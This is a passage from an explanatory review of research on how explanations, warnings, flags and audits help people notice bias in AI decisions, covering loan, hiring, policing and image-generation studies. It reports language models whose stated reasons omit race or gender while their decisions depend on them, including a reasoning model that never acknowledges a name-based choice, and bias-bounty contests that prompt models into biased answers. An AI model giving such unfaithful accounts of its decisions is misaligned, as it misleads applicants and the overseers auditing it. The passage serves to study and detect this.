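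The study's design limits these conclusions. Every participant received some disclosure between the rounds, so the second-round gains could partly reflect practice or the survey question about gender. Goyal and colleagues also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI. After the fuller disclosure, many participants recognised the bias against women's colleges but gave a neutral answer, so the ratio may understate how much their views changed.

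The study also does not reliably show whether people overrode the AI in the right cases. Explanations raised estimated accuracy by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the college version. But the researchers had built a lower repayment rate for women into the data, so participants who copied the AI's bias scored as more accurate.

### Overriding in the right cases

A better test of whether people override an AI correctly needs cases with known answers. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 participants whether the subjects of 14 real online biographies were professors or teachers. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was right about eight biographies and wrong about six, and all six errors followed gender stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and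 three male teachers as professors.

Participants saw the AI's recommendations either alone or with highlighted words from one of two models. One model used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used pronouns and words associated with gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same recommendations, including the same errors.

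People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among people who saw job-related words highlighted. Both groups saw the same recommendations, with the same stereotyped errors, so the difference in ratings came from the highlighted words. A company could exploit this by giving users explanations that highlight only job-related words.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that highlighting gendered words also made people more willing to override the AI, by 4.5 percentage points compared with highlighting job-related words. But they overrode both correct and incorrect recommendations more often. Average accuracy was 59.5 percent without highlights, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. The AI alone was 57.1 percent accurate.

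Even so, highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, participants wrongly called women professors teachers 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut that gap from about 19 points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. People who saw the gendered words highlighted were more likely to reject "teacher" for any woman, whether or not she was one. They also made slightly more errors about men professors, though that increase could be due to chance.

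Whether this counts as correcting the bias depends on the aim. An employer who wants mistakes to fall equally on men and women would welcome the change, but an individual applicant is no more likely to get the right decision. The improvement also depended on the choice of biographies. All the AI's errors followed stereotypes, so general suspicion of stereotyped recommendations helped narrow the gap between men and women. If the errors had gone against stereotypes, the same suspicion could have widened it.

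Schoeffer and colleagues found that revealing the use of gender made outcomes more equal, while Goyal and colleagues found that it made them less equal. The way each study displayed this information may explain the difference. In the Schoeffer study, the highlights marked only gender-related words, so readers who objected to those words had little other reason to trust the recommendation. In the Goyal study, the loan chart showed gender beside five ordinary features, so participants could still agree with the AI because of the other features. The studies also used different tasks and measures, with one comparing error rates and the other acceptance rates, so the display is only a plausible explanation.

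Studies of AI advice commonly find that explanations don't improve the accuracy of people's decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review, notes that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately, and that many studies found they made reliance less appropriate. In some experiments people did make better decisions with explanations, but they may only have been following an accurate AI more often. To tell whether explanations helped people judge the advice, researchers have to count correct and incorrect overrides separately.

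### Which explanations expose unfair cases

The form of an explanation affects what people notice. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four forms with 160 online workers in the United States. The participants judged predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, made by a simple model that the researchers had trained on the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. Each participant saw only one form:

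| Form | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Influence | How much weight the model gives to each feature |
| Demographic | How often people in each category, such as an age group, reoffended in the training data |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | What happened to defendants with the same or similar features |

Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions. For half of the participants, the researchers had processed the data to reduce the model's racial bias. Before this processing, race decided two of the six predictions, meaning that a defendant of the other race with the same record would have received the opposite prediction.

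Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four. They also rated the original model as less fair than the one built on processed data. Explanations about the particular defendant (sensitivity and case-based) revealed the difference between cases better than explanations about the model as a whole. The clearest statistical difference was between sensitivity and influence explanations. A sensitivity explanation states that the defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white, whereas an influence explanation lists weights showing that race counts a little in general, and the reader has to work out whether it changed this defendant's prediction.

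The sentence disclosing race's role persuaded only people who already objected to using race. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. An explanation can show that race mattered, but readers still apply their own view of whether it should. Participants who generally trusted machine learning more also gained confidence from explanations of the whole model, so these explanations could reassure the people least likely to check it.

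Dodge and colleagues measured only how fair people thought the predictions were, so their experiment does not show whether the explanations would help a judge make better decisions. Participants also saw cases in which race was decisive far more often than they would in ordinary use. In the test data, race was decisive for 23 of about 1,000 defendants, all of them near the border between the two predictions. A judge who read ten randomly chosen sensitivity explanations would have about an 80% chance of seeing no mention of race.

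A sensitivity explanation is a counterfactual, so it has the same weakness with proxies. If a model penalises women's colleges, the explanation might be that an applicant from Bryn Mawr would have got the loan had she attended Kenyon. A reader would have to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and Kenyon is coeducational to recognise this as bias against women.

### Explanations that steer people towards the bias

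Explanations can also make people follow a biased system more closely when money is at stake. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin asked online workers to act as travel agents bidding for Airbnb listings in New York. Each listing showed the host's race. An AI predicted the lowest price the host would accept, and some participants also saw colours, computed with SHAP, marking which features raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers built one AI with a strong racial bias and another with very little. For the more biased AI, the colours showed that having a Black host substantially lowered the predicted price.

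Bids to Black and white hosts became less equal when the AI was more biased, and also when participants saw explanations. This was partly because how much the AI influenced people depended on the host's race. For example, the more biased AI's advice lowered bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts.

Participants had a financial reason to act this way. If a client had a budget of $200 and a host would accept $140, a bid of $140 earned the participant half of the remaining $60, or $30. A bid of $160 earned $20, and a bid of $130 earned nothing. Black hosts in the data charged less on average (about $135, compared with $162), even for similar listings. An explanation that pointed to race therefore gave participants information they could profit from, and a participant could have recognised the bias and used it instead of correcting it.

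The effect did not last when participants then made ten more bids without the AI. These bids showed no significant unfairness between racial groups, whichever AI participants had used and whether or not they had seen explanations. Goyal and colleagues say the experiment showed that the unfairness continued, but Wang and colleagues report that it did not. Their result suggests that participants were going along with the AI without adopting its bias, though the experiment covered only one short session.

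### Explanations in ordinary sentences

All of these experiments explained simple models with highlights, charts or fixed templates. Many current systems instead produce fluent text, which can itself influence a choice. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov tested this influence in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) with 129 people choosing films. Each choice was among three films the participant had not seen, and software had estimated which would suit that person best and worst. Each film came with four points from real reviews, either as a list or as sentences written by Google's language model PaLM. A neutral explanation had two favourable and two unfavourable points, and a slanted one had three or four of one kind.

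People chose the least suitable film 38 percent of the time when its explanation leaned positive and 21 percent of the time when it leaned negative. The slant had a smaller effect in PaLM's sentences (35 against 23 percent) than in lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down symbols (40 against 19), though the samples were too small to be sure of the difference. The slant came only from which points the explanation included. A hiring tool could similarly steer a recruiter by mentioning more of the weaknesses in women's CVs, without inventing any. However, the experiment was not about identity, and recruiters can check the tool's summary against the CV.

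Participants in the loan experiment could see a red bar beside "gender", but Arcuschin and colleagues found that a language model's account of its own decision may leave gender out. A recruiter reading such an account would be in a similar position to the people who saw only job-related words highlighted, and would probably trust the system more as a result.

Asking a language model whether its decision was biased is not a reliable substitute for using an attribution method. In their hate-speech study, Wang and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-4B whether its classifications of 4,000 comments about race relied on bias or stereotypes. It flagged 86. Swapping the racial terms shifted those 86 classifications by an average of only 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, flagging 399 classifications that shifted by an average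 of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Sorting the comments using a good attribution method still separated biased from unbiased classifications more sharply than either model's answers did.

### Why explanations made loan decisions less equal

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise the AI's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Some of the participants' written comments fit this. People without explanations used their own ideas about colleges, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College", a college that the model counted in an applicant's favour. People with explanations tended to adopt the model's view, for example by writing that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

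But explanations may just have made people agree with the AI more often about everyone, without anyone accepting a reason for treating women worse. The AI predicted late repayment for three of the five women and two of the five men, so following it more closely would hurt women more. Suppose explanations made people 21 points less likely to overrule a "late" prediction and 14 points less likely to overrule a "complete" one, regardless of gender. Women's acceptance rate would change by −(3/5 × 21) + (2/5 × 14) = −7 points, and men's by −(2/5 × 21) + (3/5 × 14) = 0. Goyal and colleagues measured these same changes in the college version.

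General deference also helps explain how people could recognise the AI's gender bias and still make less equal decisions. Participants with charts often wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to answer "complete" or "neutral". Others may have noticed the gender bar and objected to it in the survey, but still followed most of the predictions. To separate deference from rationalising, researchers could give people explanations from an AI that treats men and women equally. Deference would then make people's decisions more equal, whereas the explanations would give them no justification for bias.

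Another possibility is that people did not know how the proxy was linked to the group. The survey answers fit this well. The chart alone did not make people rate the college version as less fair, and their ratings fell most when they learned which colleges were associated with women. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased. Others had trouble remembering which colleges were mixed. But this cannot fully account for the results, because explanations also made decisions less equal in the gender version, where people did not need to know about any such link.

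The studies may also have shown people too few cases. Participants judged only five women and five men applying for loans before rating the AI, which is not enough to establish a difference between acceptance rates of 40 and 60 percent. With hundreds of charts, more of them might have noticed that the same colleges kept getting red bars. But people without explanations judged the same number of applicants, so the small number of cases cannot explain why those with explanations made less equal decisions.

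The simplest explanation for users' decisions is that they deferred to the AI. They failed to recognise proxy bias, and the best explanation is that they did not know how the proxy was linked to the protected trait. Seeing more cases might help users recognise bias, but it would not necessarily make them less deferential.

### When an explanation does help

An explanation is most likely to help people recognise bias when it names the protected attribute, covers a case where that attribute was decisive, and reaches someone who objects to its use. If the system uses a proxy, people also need to know which group the feature stands for. Even then, general trust in AI can make them less likely to recognise or correct the bias. In the loan study, people who trusted AI more were less likely to recognise the proxy bias and made less equal decisions, though trust had a weaker effect on decisions after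 the disclosures.

Recognising bias is also more useful to someone whose job is to look for it. An auditor can follow up a suspicious attribution score with a paired test, and the human study by Wang and colleagues suggests that such scores help. A loan officer has to decide about a particular applicant, and learning that gender influenced the prediction does not tell the officer whether that applicant will repay.

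Users need information they can check about a person to know when to override the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others arguing that the effect of explanations on reliance depends on how much they reduce the effort of verifying a recommendation. If hiring software rejects an applicant for lacking a licence, the recruiter can look for the licence in the CV. If the software highlights the word "she", the recruiter has grounds to object but no more information about whether the applicant can do the job.

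An accurate chart does let users correct a prediction by leaving out the biased bar and adding up the others. Some participants in the loan study accepted a "late" prediction because the applicant had more negatives than positives, even though the positives would have outweighed the negatives without gender or college. Software could do that sum for them. A lender that controls the model would do better to fix the bias there, but one that buys predictions from another company may be unable to change the model and may have to rely on its staff to correct the predictions.

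## Warnings, labels and comparison tools for users

A lender that cannot fix a biased model can usually change what its loan officers see. It can add a warning, put an alert beside a particular result, reword the advice or show many outputs at once. Some of these aids work much better than others.

### General warnings and automatic labels

Many AI tools carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 103 Americans. Each participant looked at ten AI-generated pictures of disabled people and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each one in a presentation. Eight of the pictures contained a stereotype, such as a blind person wearing a blindfold, and two did not. Everyone then read "AI tools can make mistakes. Check important info." and rated the pictures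 again.

Ratings barely changed among people who received only this notice. They could see their earlier answers, which made it easy to keep them, but the notice on Google's autocomplete statements was no more effective at changing people's agreement.

Some participants also read a one-page guide, with example pictures, to four kinds of stereotype: images that invite pity, make disabled people look superhuman, centre on hospitals or death, or get equipment such as wheelchairs wrong. Their average rating of the stereotyped pictures fell by 0.6 points, significantly more than among people without the guide. The guide had no detectable effect on ratings of the other pictures, so it made people more selective rather than more negative overall. It did not change their trust in image generators, but it made them less confident in their own judgement. Some participants were still willing to use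 a stereotyped picture because they wanted the person to "look" disabled.

A label on each picture would save users from having to remember the guide. Mack and colleagues also tested labels, written by GPT-4o mini, that listed any stereotypes it detected. The labels had no significant effect overall, perhaps because so many were wrong. Of the 50 pictures, 40 were stereotyped, and the labels missed the stereotypes in 17 of them. They also reported a stereotype in 2 of the other 10. When a label was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match it about half the time. One participant remarked that AI can make mistakes but still raised a rating because the label reported no stereotypes.

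### Alerts in search results

Accurate alerts have done better. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the earlier voting experiment with 3,600 people, mostly Americans, using David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, as the candidates. Two thirds of participants saw the 15 results favouring one candidate ranked above the 15 favouring the other. The rest saw results that alternated between the two candidates.

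The researchers also assigned the alerts at random. Some people saw no alert. Others saw a banner above the results with a caution symbol and the name of the candidate the ranking favoured. A third group saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured. The table covers the people who saw biased rankings, 800 for each kind of alert. Vote manipulation power is again the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, and the next column gives the increase as a share of all 800 people.

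| Alert | Vote manipulation power | Net gain in percentage points | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Showed awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19.1 | 182 | 29 | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11.0 | 120 | 32 | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5 | 102 | 50 | 23.4% |

The banner cut the net gain by about 40 percent, and the banner and labels together cut it by about two thirds. The banner worked mainly by keeping people from switching to the favoured candidate. When labels were added, more people also switched away from that candidate. Epstein and colleagues take this as a sign of reactance, the tendency to move in the opposite direction when you feel steered.

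The labels probably helped more than the banner because they changed what people read. They hardly raised awareness of the bias above the level the banner had achieved, so awareness does not explain their extra benefit. People with labels could see that the list switched sides at the 16th result, and they spent more time and clicked more there than people without labels. This fits the earlier experiment on questions such as whether zoos should exist, in which people's opinions tended to follow the pages they opened.

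Noticing the bias without an alert gave no protection. Vote manipulation power was 67.9 percent among people who noticed it and 36.8 percent among the rest, a statistically significant difference. With a banner, people who noticed the bias shifted less than the others, by 16.7 percent compared with 23.6 percent. Epstein and colleagues conclude that awareness helps only alongside an alert, but the error ranges for the two banner figures overlap, and with labels, people who noticed the bias shifted slightly more than the others.

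Alternating the results nearly removed the effect without any alert. Of the 400 people who saw that version, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net change of about 3 percentage points. But only whoever controls the search engine can use alternation, because it corrects the ranking itself. It also suits an election with two main candidates better than a list of job applicants, where alternating men and women would equalise their positions whatever their qualifications.

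The alerts were always right because four people had rated every page in advance. A tool that real users could install would not be as reliable. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would detect slanted rankings automatically, but they also cite research in which trained people identified biased language with less than 60 percent accuracy. Their experiment used the most one-sided pages they could find and measured opinions after a single search, so subtler rankings may be harder to flag and the benefit may fade.

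### Why the search alerts worked

The warnings about a biased writing assistant, by contrast, did not reduce the shift in people's attitudes. This may be partly because those warnings came before or after the writing, whereas the search alerts stayed on screen while people decided what to open.

The search alerts were also specific, since they named the favoured candidate and the labels marked individual pages. Epstein and colleagues describe a vaccine-search experiment by Ludolph and others in which generic warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with clear facts. In the loan study, people's fairness ratings changed most when the disclosure included which colleges were associated with women.

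The task probably mattered most. Searchers who distrust the top results can scroll down to pages that favour the other candidate, but writers who distrust an assistant have to think of opposing arguments themselves, and even a suggestion they reject has already brought an argument to mind. The labels' extra benefit was associated with deeper reading, which supports this explanation.

Nobody has varied the three factors one at a time, though. Researchers could do so by giving every writer a specific warning beside each suggestion and half of them an opposing argument as well. The banner may also have revealed to participants what the researchers hoped to see, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a warning about a writing assistant gives the same hint.

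### Flags instead of instructions

An organisation can also change the wording of the advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly chose whether to describe each man as white or African American, and whether to describe him as Muslim or leave out his religion.

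One group of participants decided without AI. The others had advice from a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had either left even-handed or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag only when the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

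The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means participants were equally likely to call the police on African American and white men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. If participants called the police on 40 percent of white men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 51 percent of African American men.

| Participants | Comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
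|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African American or white | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African American or white | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

Biased instructions produced disparities that were absent without AI, and clinical experience did not clearly protect against them. Biased flags produced no significant disparity. The evidence for using flags instead of instructions is stronger for religion than for race. Judging by the published error ranges, the difference between the two is too large to be due to chance in both religious comparisons, but could be due to chance in both racial ones.

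A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so and nearly quadrupled the odds for a non-expert. A biased flag had no detectable effect on either group, possibly because people ignored it. Non-experts did not respond significantly to unbiased flags either, so for them the flags removed any benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

Clinicians responded to unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57) but not to biased ones (0.87). The difference between those figures is only borderline significant, so this desirable pattern may not hold up. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. A bias that shifted those calls between groups without increasing their number might not have raised the same doubts. The study measured decisions, so it does not show whether anyone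 recognised the bias.

A hiring program could make the same change by replacing "reject" with "no licence found", which a recruiter can check. But a flag such as "poor cultural fit" would only restate the verdict as a description.

### Showing many outputs at once

All of these aids still present one case or one list at a time. Ding and colleagues designed composite portraits to show a pattern across many images. Their software generates a large set of pictures for one prompt, discards any without a front-facing face, and rotates and scales the rest until the eyes and noses line up. It then takes the median colour at each pixel position across the pictures. They made 40 portraits this way with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A gender classifier labelled only six as women, and the portraits of criminals and marginalised people had darker skin than those of white-collar workers.

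People read the gender and skin-tone patterns about as well from the portraits as from a data table. The portraits' only clear advantage was speed, since people took 56 seconds with them and 83 with the table. Both formats lowered trust. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13, and belief that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64. Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned than Republicans who saw the table, which Ding and colleagues find promising. But this was one of two significant results in 114 tests, and chance would produce about one.

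A median also hides variety. A portrait from a generator whose doctors were 60 percent men might look much like one from a generator whose doctors were 95 percent men, whereas a table would show the difference. Ding and colleagues add that a portrait without an explanation could reinforce the stereotype it is meant to expose. The experiment with generated pictures of financial managers gives this concern some support, since viewers became more likely to pick white men for the job.

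### Coaching the person who writes the prompt

Users of an image generator can try to prevent biased output by rewording their prompts. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that comments on a prompt before the generator produces an image, which they describe in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a request for beautiful girls in a forest. The tool warned that the wording defines female beauty by physical appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

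The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to this coaching, to coaching on adding detail, or to no coaching. People given the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than the uncoached group, and more confidence in their prompts than either other group. They also found the system more frustrating than the uncoached group did. Some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and the tool flagged a request for "a cute toad". Others complained that it warned them about bias and then generated biased pictures.

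Coaching also raised trust in the system indirectly, by making people think harder about their prompts. Participants felt better able to match their trust to what the system deserved, but this was a self-rating, as were the awareness and confidence scores. These ratings do not show that anyone became better at matching their trust or at telling a biased picture from an unbiased one.

How much better prompts improve AI-generated pictures depends partly on the subject. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model rewrite prompts, which made the pictures more diverse. However, the pictures sometimes strayed from elaborate prompts, and the method had limits for disability. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, 21 people edited their own prompts on these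 topics, but this did little to improve the pictures. Mack and colleagues also watched people recognise a stereotype and then struggle to word a prompt that removed it. In such cases, coaching users on prompts would teach them about a problem that only the developer can fix.

### The cost of general suspicion

An aid can lower trust in a biased system without helping users tell it from a fair one. In the German hiring experiment, the hit rate was 41.5 percent and the false-alarm rate was 11.5 percent. If a warning raised the hit rate to 60 percent only by making people more suspicious, and sensitivity stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 23 percent. A company that tested its warning only on the biased algorithm would see a large improvement and miss the doubling of false alarms.

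False alarms can also harm people. A recruiter who distrusts every score may ignore a fair program and rely on personal judgement instead, and employers have penalised Black applicants in many field experiments. General suspicion also gives developers less reason to fix a biased product, because users would distrust the repaired version just as much.

Some extra suspicion may still be useful. Participants in the German experiment were reluctant to call the algorithm biased, and a few more false alarms are acceptable where a missed bias does more harm than an unnecessary check. But suspicion helps only if it leads to a check that can establish whether the system is biased. A warning is therefore more useful to a loan officer who can send doubtful cases for testing than to one who cannot.

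Few studies of these aids measure false alarms. Ding and colleagues did not include an unbiased generator for comparison, and they acknowledge that people may have reported what they already assumed about AI. The guide to disability stereotypes has better support because its readers also rated pictures without stereotypes. But each participant saw only two such pictures, and the evidence is limited to what people said they would use.

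### Users testing together

Users can also pool their outputs, which gives them comparisons that no single user has. In September 2020, Twitter users began testing whether the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes one test in which the cropped preview seemed to favour Mitch McConnell, a white senator, however the user arranged the picture. Many others then ran their own tests. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the company promised in October 2020 to rely less on the algorithm, and in May 2021 it gave all users previews without algorithmic cropping.

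The campaign changed the product, but public attention is an unreliable way to choose which biases to investigate. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that a complaint about gender bias in the same algorithm had drawn less attention in January 2019, even though some of the users involved were computer scientists with relevant expertise. A bias against a small group may be even less likely to attract enough people to test it.

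Shared examples are also a poor sample. Suppose a fair cropping algorithm chooses between a white face and a Black face at random, and 10,000 users each try five pairs of photographs. About 310 of them will see the white face chosen all five times. If only those users post their results, their posts will look like overwhelming evidence of bias. In real tests, differences in lighting, background or position may also affect which face is chosen. A reporting channel would be more informative if it asked for every attempt, including those that showed no sign of bias.

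Some organisations have run contests that pay outsiders to report bias in AI systems. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identified five such programmes between 2021 and 2024. Twitter ran the first, which gave participants one week to work on its image-cropping code and offered a total of $7,000 to five winners. A later one, run by the US Department of Defense, asked the public to test a language model through a chat window, with no coding required. The winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

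Contests, like public complaints, can draw more attention to some biases than others. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, which critics said would discourage entrants from looking for bias against small groups such as transgender people. Most winners across the programmes had technical backgrounds, so contests may miss what affected people without such skills would find. Companies have also been slow to adopt contests. Kucenko and colleagues found no company besides Twitter that had run one on its own AI tool. They list possible reasons, including bad publicity, false reports and the work of checking each claim.

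Checking an AI system for bias is harder than it looks, because a single biased answer could be a fluke. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at Penn State in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts, each with a screenshot of one biased answer. The researchers adapted 66 of the prompts, ran them repeatedly on nine language models, and counted 53 (80 percent) as reproducible.

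That figure is based on lenient criteria. A prompt with two options passed if any of the nine models chose the same option in more than 70 percent of 20 runs. If every model had chosen by coin toss on each run, a prompt would still have passed about 32 percent of the time. A model may also choose the same option every time because it is the better answer, not because the model is biased. A free-text prompt passed if any model gave a single biased response.

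In a stricter contest, entrants must submit proof that the organiser can verify. Kucenko and colleagues describe a scheme by Globus-Harris and others in which an entrant names a group of people for whom a model performs badly and submits a second model that does better for them. The organiser tests both on data the entrant has not seen. If the improvement is real, the organiser pays according to the size of the improvement and of the group, and builds the correction into the original model. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than purely algorithmic approaches.

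This scheme deals with flukes and selective reporting, but its organiser needs records that include the correct outcome for each person. It also cannot repair data that leaves a group out or records its members unfairly. If past recruiters rejected good applicants with Turkish names, a model that repeats their decisions will look accurate.

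## What auditors, developers and courts can examine

Applicants and contest entrants can usually see only an AI system's outputs. The employer or lender that runs the system also has records of past decisions, and the developer has the training data and can inspect the calculations inside the model. Auditors, regulators and courts can examine whatever these companies share voluntarily or are legally required to disclose.

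### What each kind of access adds

An outsider who can submit thousands of invented applications can run a large paired test. But the outsider has to guess the employer's prompt, and the same model can treat groups equally with one prompt and unequally with another. An auditor who works with the employer can test the actual prompt on real applications.

The employer's logs show what happened to real applicants. Swapping names would never reveal the penalty in the hypothetical screening program that takes off one point for each year out of work. If the logs recorded gender, they might show that women had average gaps of two years and men half a year, so women lost 1.5 more points on average. Logs can also show whether recruiters followed the scores and whether a disparity appeared after an update. But the auditor still has to compare applicants with similar qualifications.

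Auditors can examine training data for likely sources of a bias, such as past recruiters' choices. But later training can weaken or reverse a pattern in the data, so they also have to test the finished model.

Developers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Activations can indicate whether the model has inferred an applicant's race, and developers can change them to see whether the decision changes.

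### Gaps that appeared with realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) starts with a simple test that language models usually pass. The researchers took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. On this test, the four models with downloadable weights recommended Black and white candidates for interviews at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

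The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the realistic prompts, interview rates differed by up to 12 points. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

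The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to give a brief reason before answering. It returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to candidates in the top 10 percent. An employer who had tested the first prompt and then tightened the standard would have wrongly believed the gap was still gone.

The gaps were about as large without the diversity language on Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause. Similar gaps appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. Karvonen and Marks do not establish why such details bring out the bias.

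The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in them, even in conditions with a clear gap between groups. Claude Sonnet 4, when allowed to reason at length, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision depended on the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never acknowledged this, which makes it an unverbalized bias. For example, it accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" "despite some format issues" but rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker" partly for its "outdated resume format".

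### Editing race and gender inside the model

Instructions did not reliably prevent the bias, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers it uses to represent each word or part of a word. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for text about Black people and text about white people tend to be in different places, the line between the two averages gives a direction for race.

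The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out for race and gender at every layer of the model:

1. Average the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋. Karvonen and Marks used short artificial scenarios for this, rather than résumés.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers do not dominate, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
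3. Find the neutral midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The product r·u measures how far r lies along the direction u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, shift each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and both vary equally, so the scaling in step 2 makes no difference. The average activation is (5, 5) for white-sounding names and (1, 2) for Black-sounding names. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The two averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, so the midpoint is 4.5.

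The model now reads one résumé under two names. Its activation is (6, 7) with the white-sounding name and (2, 4) with the Black-sounding one, which lie at 9 and 4 along u. The edit moves the first back by 4.5 and the second forward by 0.5:

(6, 7) − 4.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 4.3)

(2, 4) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 4.3)

The activations are now identical, so the name can no longer affect the decision through them. In a real model, the two versions would also differ in other directions that the edit doesn't change, so the name could still have some effect.

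The edit cut the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network. The researchers compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which they considered broadly similar in prestige. The race direction came from unrelated scenarios, so its success here suggests the models were responding at least partly to race, not just to the colleges' prestige.

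The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the fourth, Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67.0 percent of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But raising the less favoured group to the level of the other would increase the overall rate by only about half the gap between them. A rise of 13.5 points would therefore require a gap of about 27 points, and none of the gaps they report is close to that. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to check the quality of its choices again.

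Only someone with the model's weights can make the edit. Karvonen and Marks could apply it to the four open-weight models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, whose developers would have to do it themselves. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Internal differences without a hiring gap

Ideally, an auditor could find a bias inside a model before a new prompt brought it out. Karvonen and Marks saw signs that models with more internal features related to race or gender later showed larger gaps. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them.

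Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents expertise in the activations of three small models. To find it, they averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". An activation's expertise score is how far it lies along this direction.

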